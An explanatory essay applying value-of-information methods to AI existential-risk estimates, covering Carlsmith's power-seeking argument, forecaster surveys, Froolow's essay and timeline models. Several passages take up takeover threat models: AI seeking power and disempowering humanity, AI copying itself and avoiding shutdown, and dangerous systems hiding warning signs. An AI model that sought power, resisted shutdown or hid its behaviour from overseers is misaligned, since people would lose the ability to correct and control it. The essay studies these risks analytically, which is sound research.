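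The rankings can be compared if the weights are treated as the probability that each man is right. In this illustration, the chance that humans fail to make the goals safe explains about 85% of the variance in the risk, the chance that the AI fails to correct its own goals explains 11%, and the chance that containment fails explains less than 2%.

Baum and colleagues also discuss the decision of how strictly to confine an AI. Strict confinement makes containment more likely to hold, but it may prevent the AI from learning human values through contact with people. If confinement doesn't affect whether the AI corrects its own goals, the probability of that correction scales the risk equally at every level of strictness, so its EVPPI is zero even though it ranks second by variance. The probability that containment fails could matter to the decision, even though it ranks last. But the comparison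 depends above all on how much each degree of confinement changes the two probabilities it affects, which Baum and colleagues did not estimate.

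## Carlsmith's six-step argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assigned a probability to every step of an argument similar to Barrett and Baum's diagram, which had no probabilities. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith asks whether they will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilization.

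Carlsmith divides the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. He does not put much weight on any of these numbers. With his low or high values for the steps, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

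Open Philanthropy invited twelve reviewers to give their own probabilities. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI researcher Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the 5% figure "much too low". He would also reframe the argument so that survival requires several things to go right. Later, the company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows Carlsmith's values, the range among the nine reviewers who gave a number for every step, and the superforecasters' medians.

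| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 25–90% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–90% | 25% |
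| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |

The superforecasters give higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower probabilities to the last three. Multiplying their medians for the six steps gives about 0.2%, although their overall estimate is 1%. Carlsmith says he has not moved his estimates far towards theirs, partly because their written arguments did not persuade him.

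The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of the argument in Analytica, a visual modelling program. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes this version and puts the reviewers' median probability of catastrophe at 9.15%. The median of the reviewers' own overall figures is just under 3%. The model's figure is probably higher because it multiplies the median answers to the six questions instead of taking the median of the reviewers' totals.

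The project also fits a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers to each question. With those distributions as inputs, about a tenth of the results exceed 17% and about a twentieth exceed 27%. The article's one sensitivity analysis widens the uncertainty about all six steps together. Starting from Carlsmith's values, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the uncertainty grows, while the mean hardly moves. The mean is stable because the model treats the steps as independent, so the mean result is the product of the steps' means, however uncertain each step is. The analysis does not vary the steps one at a time, so it cannot rank them.

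### Adding a decision to the model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends models partly as a way to estimate the value of policies, but its own model includes no policies and outputs only a probability. EVPPI is therefore undefined unless the only decision is what probability to report, with a penalty for error. Calculating EVPPI for any other decision requires adding options and payoffs to the model.

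The simplest addition is a safety programme that costs *c* and removes a fixed fraction *r* of the risk, whatever the risk turns out to be. The catastrophe would cost *L*. Write *x*ᵢ for the uncertain probability of step *i* and μᵢ for its mean, and suppose for now that the six inputs are independent. The expected loss that the programme avoids is then

$$b = r\,L\,\mu_1\mu_2\mu_3\mu_4\mu_5\mu_6$$

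and the best choice under current knowledge is to pay if *b* is greater than *c*. Learning the exact value of one step replaces μᵢ with *x*ᵢ and leaves the other means alone. It therefore multiplies the expected benefit by *x*ᵢ/μᵢ, the ratio of the step's true value to its mean. Putting this into the definition of EVPPI gives

$$\text{EVPPI}(x_i) = \mathbb{E}\left\{\max\left(b\,\frac{x_i}{\mu_i} - c,\; 0\right)\right\} - \max(b - c,\; 0)$$

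The size of the catastrophe, the strength of the programme and the other five steps matter only through *b*. The value of learning a step's probability therefore depends on how widely its ratio can vary and how far *b* is from *c*, the point of indifference. The same rule applies to the three-input example, where timing ranked first because its ratio was either 0 or 2, a wider range than for ability or effectiveness.

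To see how much the ratio matters, suppose the programme's expected benefit is 100, and compare three steps that differ in how uncertain they are. The numbers are invented, and each step's possible values are equally likely.

| Possible values of the step | Mean | Cost 80 | Cost 100 | Cost 130 | Cost 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 100% | 95% | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% or 50% | 40% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
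| 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% | 40% | 33.1 | 43.1 | 29.4 | 11.9 |

Learning the first step exactly can move the expected benefit only to about 95 or 105, so it can change the decision only if the cost falls between those values. The last step spans two orders of magnitude, and learning it could put the benefit at 2.5, 25, 125 or 247.5. At a cost of 80, the funder would avoid a wasteful purchase by learning that the benefit is 2.5 or 25. At a cost of 200, learning that the benefit is 247.5 would justify a purchase that the funder would otherwise turn down. The second and third steps both have a mean of 40%, so a modeller cannot tell them apart from a point estimate.

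Variance is again an unreliable guide. Suppose one step has a 10% chance of being impossible and otherwise has a probability of 90%, while another step's probability is equally likely to be 30% or 60%. The two steps explain the same amount of variance in the risk. If the expected benefit is again 100 and the programme costs 60, learning the first step's probability is worth 6 and learning the second's is worth nothing. If the programme costs 120, learning the first is worth nothing and learning the second is worth 6.7.

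### What the published estimates imply

Carlsmith's point estimates contain no spread, but they still limit the value of learning about each step. At most, one could learn whether a step will happen, given the earlier ones. A funder who would otherwise pay would save the whole cost *c* after learning that the step won't happen, but would still pay after learning that it will. The value of learning about step *i* therefore cannot exceed (1 − μᵢ)*c*.

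At Carlsmith's values, that limit is 60% of the programme's cost for steps 3 and 5, 35% for steps 1 and 4, 20% for step 2 and 5% for step 6. With the superforecasters' medians in place of the means, the limit is 95% for step 5, 75% for step 4 and 60% for step 6, which moves step 6 from last place to third. Carlsmith regards step 6 as largely a matter of ethics, so research may not be able to settle it. Recent progress makes it reasonable to think step 1, that such systems will be feasible by 2070, is now nearly certain. Anyone who thinks so would gain almost nothing from studying that question, although the exact date could still matter for other decisions.

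A funder who would otherwise decline will change their mind only if learning about a step raises the expected benefit enough to justify the programme's cost. Because no probability can exceed 1, learning about one step can raise the expected benefit from *b* to at most *b*/μᵢ. This is an increase of about 5% for step 6, at 95%, and a factor of 2.5 for step 5, at 40%. If the programme costs three times its expected benefit, none of Carlsmith's steps can be worth studying on its own, though learning several together might be.

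The reviewers' estimates allow a fuller calculation, again only as an illustration. It uses the nine reviewers who answered every question and assumes that their answers to each question are equally likely values and that the steps are independent. Multiplying the mean probabilities for the steps gives 5.6%. The table shows each step's EVPPI for programmes with an expected benefit of 100.

| Step | Cost 50 | Cost 100 | Cost 150 |
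|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | 1.2 | 13.6 | 0 |
| 2. Incentives to build | 2.2 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 7.9 | 22.1 | 0.4 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 3.6 | 19.3 | 1.4 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 6.8 | 24.2 | 5.3 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |

Alignment and disempowerment are the top two inputs for the two cheaper programmes, and their order depends on the programme's cost. Disempowerment explains the most variance, but learning about alignment is worth more to someone deciding on the cheapest programme, because two reviewers gave alignment values so low that even that programme would clearly be a waste. Feasibility, the step that depends on timelines, never ranks above fourth.

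These figures depend on very few opinions. At a cost of 50, Thorstad's answers alone account for about 70% of the value of learning about alignment and 80% of the value of learning about disempowerment. If a funder gave those answers less weight, learning about either step would be worth much less, though alignment would still be hard to dismiss altogether because a second reviewer puts it at 15%.

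The ranking also assumes that the programme removes a fraction of the total risk. If it instead cut the probability of step 3 by five percentage points, whatever that probability is, the benefit would be 0.05 multiplied by the probabilities of the other five steps and by the loss. The benefit would not depend on the initial probability of step 3, so the EVPPI of that input would be zero. A funder deciding whether to support such alignment research would then learn more from studying whether humans could contain a misaligned system than from studying how likely alignment is to be hard.

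The value of researching a step also depends on how the modeller divides the argument. Carlsmith gives a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. Its last step combines damage, disempowerment and catastrophe. Perfect information about that step is worth at most 80% of the programme's cost, a higher limit than for any of the six original steps. This is another reason to value steps in groups as well as individually.

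### When the steps are correlated

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they already account for one kind of dependence between the steps. His figure for step 5, for example, is the chance of disempowerment given that the first four steps have happened. But the modeller may also be wrong about several of the probabilities for the same reason, and multiplying the six mean probabilities does not account for this.

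Carlsmith discusses one possible shared cause of large-scale damage and permanent disempowerment. If AI capabilities rise very quickly, people will have less time to learn from early failures, which makes both more likely. But early damage might also leave the world better prepared to prevent a takeover, because he expects serious incidents to bring recalls, new laws and international agreements.

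For two steps, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the relevant identity:

$$\mathbb{E}(xy) = \mathbb{E}(x)\,\mathbb{E}(y) + \operatorname{cov}(x,y)$$

When the two inputs tend to be high together, their covariance is positive and the mean risk is higher than the product of the means. With the nine reviewers' answers, the average risk is 5.6% if a simulation draws each step from a different reviewer at random, but 11.2% if it keeps each reviewer's six answers together. The average doubles because reviewers who gave high numbers for one step tended to give high numbers for the others. This is enough to reverse a decision, since a programme that costs 150 and seemed to be worth 100 would now be worth 200.

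Correlation also changes what each step can reveal. Suppose that each of two steps is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, and that a programme costing 50 avoids a loss of 400 multiplied by both probabilities. There are three simple cases:

- If the steps are independent, the expected benefit is 100. Learning that one step is low cuts it to 40, so the EVPPI of either step is 5.
- If the steps are always high or low together, the expected benefit is 136. Learning that one is low now reveals that the other is low too, and the benefit falls to 16. The EVPPI of either step rises to 17, and learning the second adds nothing.
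- If one is always high when the other is low, the benefit is 64 in every case, and learning either step is worth nothing.

When inputs are correlated, the analyst needs the expected benefit given each value of *x*ᵢ, including what that value implies about the other steps, which the ratio *x*ᵢ/μᵢ alone doesn't give. The regression method finds this without further work if the simulated inputs have the right correlations. If a shared cause such as the speed of progress drives several steps, that cause may be the best thing to study, but the analyst must add it to the model before calculating its EVPPI. Carlsmith tried sampling the steps from ranges and warned that this missed some correlations.

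### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is mainly about the spread of estimates. A health economist wrote it under the name Froolow for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations. They argued that the factors used to estimate the number of civilizations are so uncertain that the average can be high even if there is a large chance of none.

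Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's argument with two changes. Froolow told respondents to assume that advanced AI had been invented, which removed the first step, and added a question about the chance that nobody would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

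Froolow then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, picking a respondent at random for each question and using that person's answer. Each forecast is the product of its answers, and because no probability can exceed 1, a single very low answer makes the whole forecast low. About half of the forecasts came out below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The ordinary mean of the forecasts was about 9.65%. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts much more influence than the ordinary mean does.

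Froolow then asks which questions separate safe worlds, with a risk below 3%, from dangerous ones, with a risk above 35%. For each question, he plots the answers in the two groups and compares their shapes. In the summary, he names the chance that alignment is easy as the best early way to tell the groups apart, and recommends moving resources towards such questions and away from asking when AI will arrive. In the results section, however, the highest value of information belongs to two other questions, whether someone will deliberately give AI a catastrophic task and whether humans could contain a misaligned AI. Froolow sets the first aside as a different kind of disaster, so containment has the highest value among the remaining questions.

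This analysis does not support the comparison with timelines, because the date of arrival was not one of its inputs. The nine reviewers' estimates do include feasibility by 2070, and they agree with Froolow's recommendation under the assumptions used above. Comparing safe and dangerous worlds also does not yet give an EVPPI. The boundaries of 3% and 35% relate to the contest, and a funder's boundary would depend on what her options cost.

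The method draws each answer independently, and Froolow acknowledges that ignoring correlation between the inputs is a serious weakness. When readers pressed the point, he kept each respondent's answers together and got an ordinary mean of about 17%, nearly double the original, although missing answers account for part of the difference. The headline figure rose only to 2.3%, but it was more sensitive to outliers. When Froolow dropped extreme answers, as another reader suggested, it rose to about 7%, and only the containment question still had answers spanning an order of magnitude.

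### Why a one-off choice depends only on the mean

Several readers objected that the headline figure of 1.6% is the wrong number for making decisions. Suppose a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would make the bet look unfavourable. Similarly, if a catastrophe would cost 100 and a safety programme costing 5 would prevent it, a funder should pay for the programme at a risk of 9.65% but not at 1.6%.

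*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also concludes that uncertainty about the steps lowers the median risk but does not reduce the danger that matters for a decision based on expected value. The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns the chance that there are no other civilizations, which grows as the factors become more uncertain.

The objection is correct for a funder who must choose once, without learning more, but Froolow replies that funders can learn more first. He compares AI risk to a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder tells the owner that the true figure is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. The average risk is still 10%, but the owner now has a reason to find out who did the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a fire costs 100, and that rewiring costs 5 and lowers the risk to 1%. Rewiring without asking is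 worthwhile, but there is an 82% chance that the wiring is already sound, so finding out first saves about 4 on average.

This is a value-of-information argument, because what the owner learns could change what she does. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* estimates the value of perfect information about the risk as a whole when it says that knowing whether the world is low-risk could save "potentially trillions of dollars" of unnecessary safety infrastructure. Its recommendation to study containment first is a claim about EVPPI. Both claims depend on costs and options that the essay leaves out. For example, if a programme breaks even at a risk of 3%, perfect information would be worth at most about half the programme's price, because the risk is below 3% in about half of the simulated worlds.

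The reply also depends on what the survey answers mean. One critic imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first believes survival will depend on something like a coin toss in 2040, which no research could predict. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and doesn't know which. Research before the decision could be worth a great deal to the second respondent and nothing to the first, but the simulation treats their answers the same way. Conversely, 42 people might disagree widely about a question that no study could settle in time. Estimating EVPPI would have required asking each respondent how far their own answer might move if they learned more.

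## Forecasting questions ranked by how far they would change beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked AI experts and superforecasters how far particular events would move their estimates of AI risk. The result is the closest thing to a published value-of-information ranking for AI risk, although it measures value by how much beliefs would change rather than how much decisions would improve.

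*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that estimate a lot, typically one each by 2030, 2050 and 2070. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers, in which each branch shows the new estimate if an event does or doesn't happen.

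The researchers turned these answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters thought about each one for about a minute, and colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. The researchers used these quick judgements to draw up a shortlist, then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered a few questions each. Initially, the average probability of extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts.

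### How the study measured a change of belief

Each respondent gave three probabilities per question. *P(U)* is the chance of extinction by 2100, *P(c)* is the chance that the question's answer turns out to be yes, and *P(U | c)* is the chance of extinction if it does. Together they fix the chance of extinction if the answer is no:

$$P(U \mid \neg c) = \frac{P(U) - P(c)\,P(U \mid c)}{1 - P(c)}$$

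The institute measures the distance between an old belief *p* and a new one *q* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no event it is

$$KL(q \,\|\, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The value of information (VOI) of a question is the average of this distance over the two possible answers:

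$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,KL\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,KL\big(P(U \mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

An event scores low if it would greatly change a forecaster's beliefs but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would hardly change them.

Someone who is already nearly sure that AI won't cause extinction cannot expect to learn much, so their raw scores are tiny. To compare people, McCaslin and colleagues divide each score by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen, which is the most that person could gain. This maximum is the entropy of *U*, or −*P(U)* ln *P(U)* − (1 − *P(U)*) ln(1 − *P(U)*). The result is the percentage of maximum VOI.

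One superforecaster's answers show how the calculation works. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or similar parts of ordinary life. The forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The extinction estimate would rise to 10% if the event happened and fall to about 0.05% if it did not. The divergence is 0.367 for a yes and 0.00015 for a no, so the VOI is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020. That is 25% of the maximum for this forecaster, 0.0079. More than nine-tenths of the VOI comes from the yes outcome, despite its low probability.

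### Which questions scored highest

The table gives average percentages of the maximum for some of the questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
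| Developers shut down a costly AI by 2050 after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high and safety efforts are weak | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

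The superforecasters mostly favoured questions about concrete harm, while the experts learned more from questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. Sometimes the same answer would move the groups in opposite directions. If no capable and aligned AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of the risk by half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have pictured a world with no AI that capable, aligned or not. The study can't show whether expertise explains these differences, because all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical.

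The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the public forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human–machine intelligence question in the table came from one of the platforms.

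The comparison favours the interview questions. Most of the 13 that the superforecasters rated in depth were selected because the same people, or the stand-ins for the experts, had already judged them informative. The platform questions were selected only for popularity, and platforms don't try to maximize this measure. The result supports looking for informative questions and discarding weak ones, but the average for all 75 could be much lower than for the 13.

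The order of the questions is even less reliable. With only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts per question, no two questions had significantly different average scores. The top two superforecaster scores each depend heavily on one person. Without the respondent in the worked example, the average for the question about being shut out of ordinary life falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. When the researchers resampled the superforecasters' answers, the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI kept its rank most consistently among the questions for later dates, although its average was only a quarter of the top question's.

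Conditional forecasts are also hard to make and to check. Many respondents at first gave answers that implied the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible, and the researchers asked them to revise. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if the event never happens, and even if it does, the final outcome may be unknown until 2100. In 2030 the institute can check whether respondents change their minds as they predicted, but that won't show whether their new beliefs are right.

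### Why a large change of belief can be worth nothing

Like variance, the institute's VOI is an EVPPI for someone whose only task is to report an estimate. The forecaster is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens, and a question's VOI equals the expected improvement in that score. With the squared penalty that suits variance, the question that gave the superforecaster in the worked example 25% of the maximum gain would give only about 5%.

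The ranking can reverse for anyone choosing between actions. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 5% risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100. A programme costing 1 would remove a quarter of the risk. It breaks even at a risk of 4%, so she intends to fund it. Before she does, she could learn either whether a major AI disaster will occur or whether a laboratory test will find a dangerous flaw in current systems.

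| Question | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Percentage of maximum VOI | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major disaster | 1% | 60% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 0 |
| Laboratory test | 50% | 7% | 3% | 2.2% | 0.125 |

The disaster question is nearly three times as informative by the institute's measure, but it is worth nothing to the funder because she would pay for the programme whatever the answer. The test moves her estimate of the risk by only two percentage points, but if it finds no flaw, her estimate falls below 4% and she saves 0.25 by not funding the programme. The probability that it finds no flaw is one half, so the test's EVPPI is 0.125.

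The disaster question becomes valuable if she has a stronger option for emergencies. Suppose she could instead spend 20 on measures that remove 90% of the risk. At a risk of 60%, those measures have a net benefit of 34, against 14 for the ordinary programme, so she would gain 20 by switching to them if she learned that the disaster will occur. She has a 1% chance of learning this, so the EVPPI rises to 0.20 and the disaster question ranks above the test.

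A funder deciding this year also cannot find out early whether AI will kill a million people by 2050. Such questions are better suited to contingency plans, in which a government decides now what it would do if the event occurred. The pathogen question is closer to a research topic, since biologists can study what is feasible without waiting for a disaster.

The institute's ranking can suggest inputs for a decision model, but a low-ranked question may still be worth including, as the programme's effectiveness was in the three-input example.

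### Could a warning event lower the risk?

The experts generally treated harmful AI behaviour as a sign of greater future risk. On average, they would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.4 if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, and by 0.6 if no such shutdown happened. Will Aldred, who read the institute's summary, questioned this because a warning event, though evidence that AI is dangerous, might reduce the risk overall by prompting the sort of response that Carlsmith expects from serious incidents. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding behaviour that would give a warning.

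The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wondered about this too and suggested some possible reasons for the experts' answers. It also said it hopes to study which kinds of worrying AI behaviour would draw different responses from policymakers.

The superforecasters' top question requires that the response fail, so a yes answer already rules out much of the benefit Aldred has in mind. The expert who proposed the question about people being shut out of ordinary life also specified that the response be insufficient, but the institute's summary of the final question has no such condition. If that event occurred, one of the eight superforecasters would lower their estimate of the probability of extinction, and three would not change it.

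Aldred's objection depends on the difference between what an event reveals and what it causes. The blogger Scott Alexander draws the same distinction in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). He points out that a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy if that party wins is little help in judging the effect of voting for it. A forecast that mixes what an event reveals with what it causes is still useful to someone watching for danger, who wants to know everything a warning event implies, but someone deciding whether to publicize a frightening demonstration of AI behaviour needs to know what the publicity would cause.

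A funder also needs to know how much her own programme would reduce the risk after the event. If a disaster led governments to spend heavily on safety, the risk could be higher than it is today even though her programme had become redundant. The risk could also fall because developers had become willing to adopt her programme, which would then be worth more. A conditional estimate of extinction risk doesn't show how the programme's value has changed, so an EVPPI calculation would need estimates of the risk with and without the programme for each answer to the forecasting question.

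### Questions that would narrow a disagreement

McCaslin and colleagues also define a value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The researchers measure disagreement by how much each person would gain, in expected log score, by adopting the other's probability of extinction if the other were right. They calculate it for the pair's current probabilities, then for their probabilities after a yes and after a no. They average the last two results, weighted by a compromise between the pair's estimates of how likely a yes is. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus this average. If it is negative, the answer would probably increase the disagreement.

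The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* used this measure to study why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%.

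A simple example helps explain why the effect was so small. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think a certain event has an even chance of happening. If it happened, the expert would move to 30% and the sceptic to 1.5%. If it didn't, they would move to 10% and 0.5%. The gap between them is 19 points today and would become 28.5 or 9.5, which again averages 19. In general, if two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happened will not, on average, narrow the gap between them, measured either in percentage points or by the institute's formula.

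Now suppose the expert and the sceptic would both put the risk at 25% if the event happened and at zero if it didn't, but the expert thinks the event is 80% likely and the sceptic thinks it is 4% likely. They again start at 20% and 1%, but this time either answer would end their disagreement. So a question can narrow a dispute only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is.

The institute's groups agreed on some of the most prominent questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They differed greatly over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals and how well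 society would respond, and little of the disagreement on these questions will be settled by 2030.

A question can narrow a dispute without helping anyone make a decision. If a programme is worth its cost at a risk of 0.5%, both people in the example already support it, and bringing their estimates together would not change that. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. It is reasonable to learn from the answer, but this would be an odd question for a funder to research.

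### What later forecasts have changed

Most of the questions in the disagreement study resolve in 2030, and the institute does not seem to have published a new ranking of them or of the conditional-tree questions. Since 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts about AI. Re-ranking the questions would require new conditional estimates, so changes in the panel's forecasts are not enough.

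The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 made in summer 2025 with those made in April and May 2026. On a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

AI sometimes progressed faster than forecasters expected. The panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its median forecasts were between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example,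 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of the year.

Such errors affect the ranking because a question's value depends on how likely each answer is. Suppose a forecaster would put the risk of extinction at 2% if a certain capability appeared by 2030 and at 0.75% if it did not. If the capability is 20% likely, the forecaster's overall estimate of the risk is 1%, and the question scores 1.9% of the maximum. If progress makes the capability 95% likely, the estimate rises to 1.9%, but the question's score falls to about 0.3% of the maximum because the estimate is already close to the 2% it would reach if the capability appeared.

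The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were also unstable. In early 2024, seven of them took a second survey about combinations of the top questions. By then, two had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events or working through the scenarios may explain the change.

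That second survey also includes estimates for combinations of events, which single-question scores leave out. If all four of the top risk-raising events happened, the superforecasters would multiply their average estimate by 10.7, and if none happened, they would cut it to about 0.3 times its current value. An analyst needs estimates like these to value several pieces of information together, but even four yes-or-no questions produce 16 scenarios, each needing two forecasts.

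AI forecasters could make this work much cheaper. According to Alexander, they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to believe AI still trails top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and the institute is preparing a new test. It is also using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed, to test how well AI distinguishes causation from correlation.

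## Forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

In the decisions considered so far, the arrival date of advanced AI has ranked anywhere from first to last, but none of those decisions was about timing. The date should matter most to someone choosing between kinds of work that produce results at different times.

### How three models arrive at a date

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model. It assumes, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains, that AI capabilities rise continuously with more training compute (computing power) and with work on better algorithms. The product of training compute and software efficiency is called effective compute. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), outlines the steps:

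1. Estimate how much effective compute it would take to train human-level AI, using the human brain as a guide.
2. Divide AI research into many tasks, and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%.
3. Let automation speed up research, which makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040 according to the AI Futures Project, or 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

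Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model of the kind economists use for climate policy. It links AI development to the automation of work and to economic growth, and investment in AI responds to what happens in the model. With its median settings, human-level AI arrives in 2034. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying the general dynamics of automation but calls its quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

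The AI Futures Model starts from measurements of AI, mainly METR's time horizons, instead of measurements of the human brain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The model extrapolates these horizons to the length at which AI could replace an AI developer's whole coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, and for the help that AI gives to AI research. It then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. At that milestone, called the Superhuman AI Researcher, developers would no longer need human researchers.

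### What moves the dates

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents results from 10,000 random draws of the inputs to Davidson's model, along with what it calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Davidson had built on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Later data showed that both forecasts were close on developers' spending and the amount of computing a dollar would buy, but algorithmic progress was 200% a year, compared with the 30% they expected. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about a single task. Readers of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* cited this error when they asked how far one new data point could move such forecasts.

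Neither a sensitivity analysis nor EVPPI reveals this kind of error. Both consider only the input values that the modeller thinks plausible, so an input looks unimportant if its range is too narrow.

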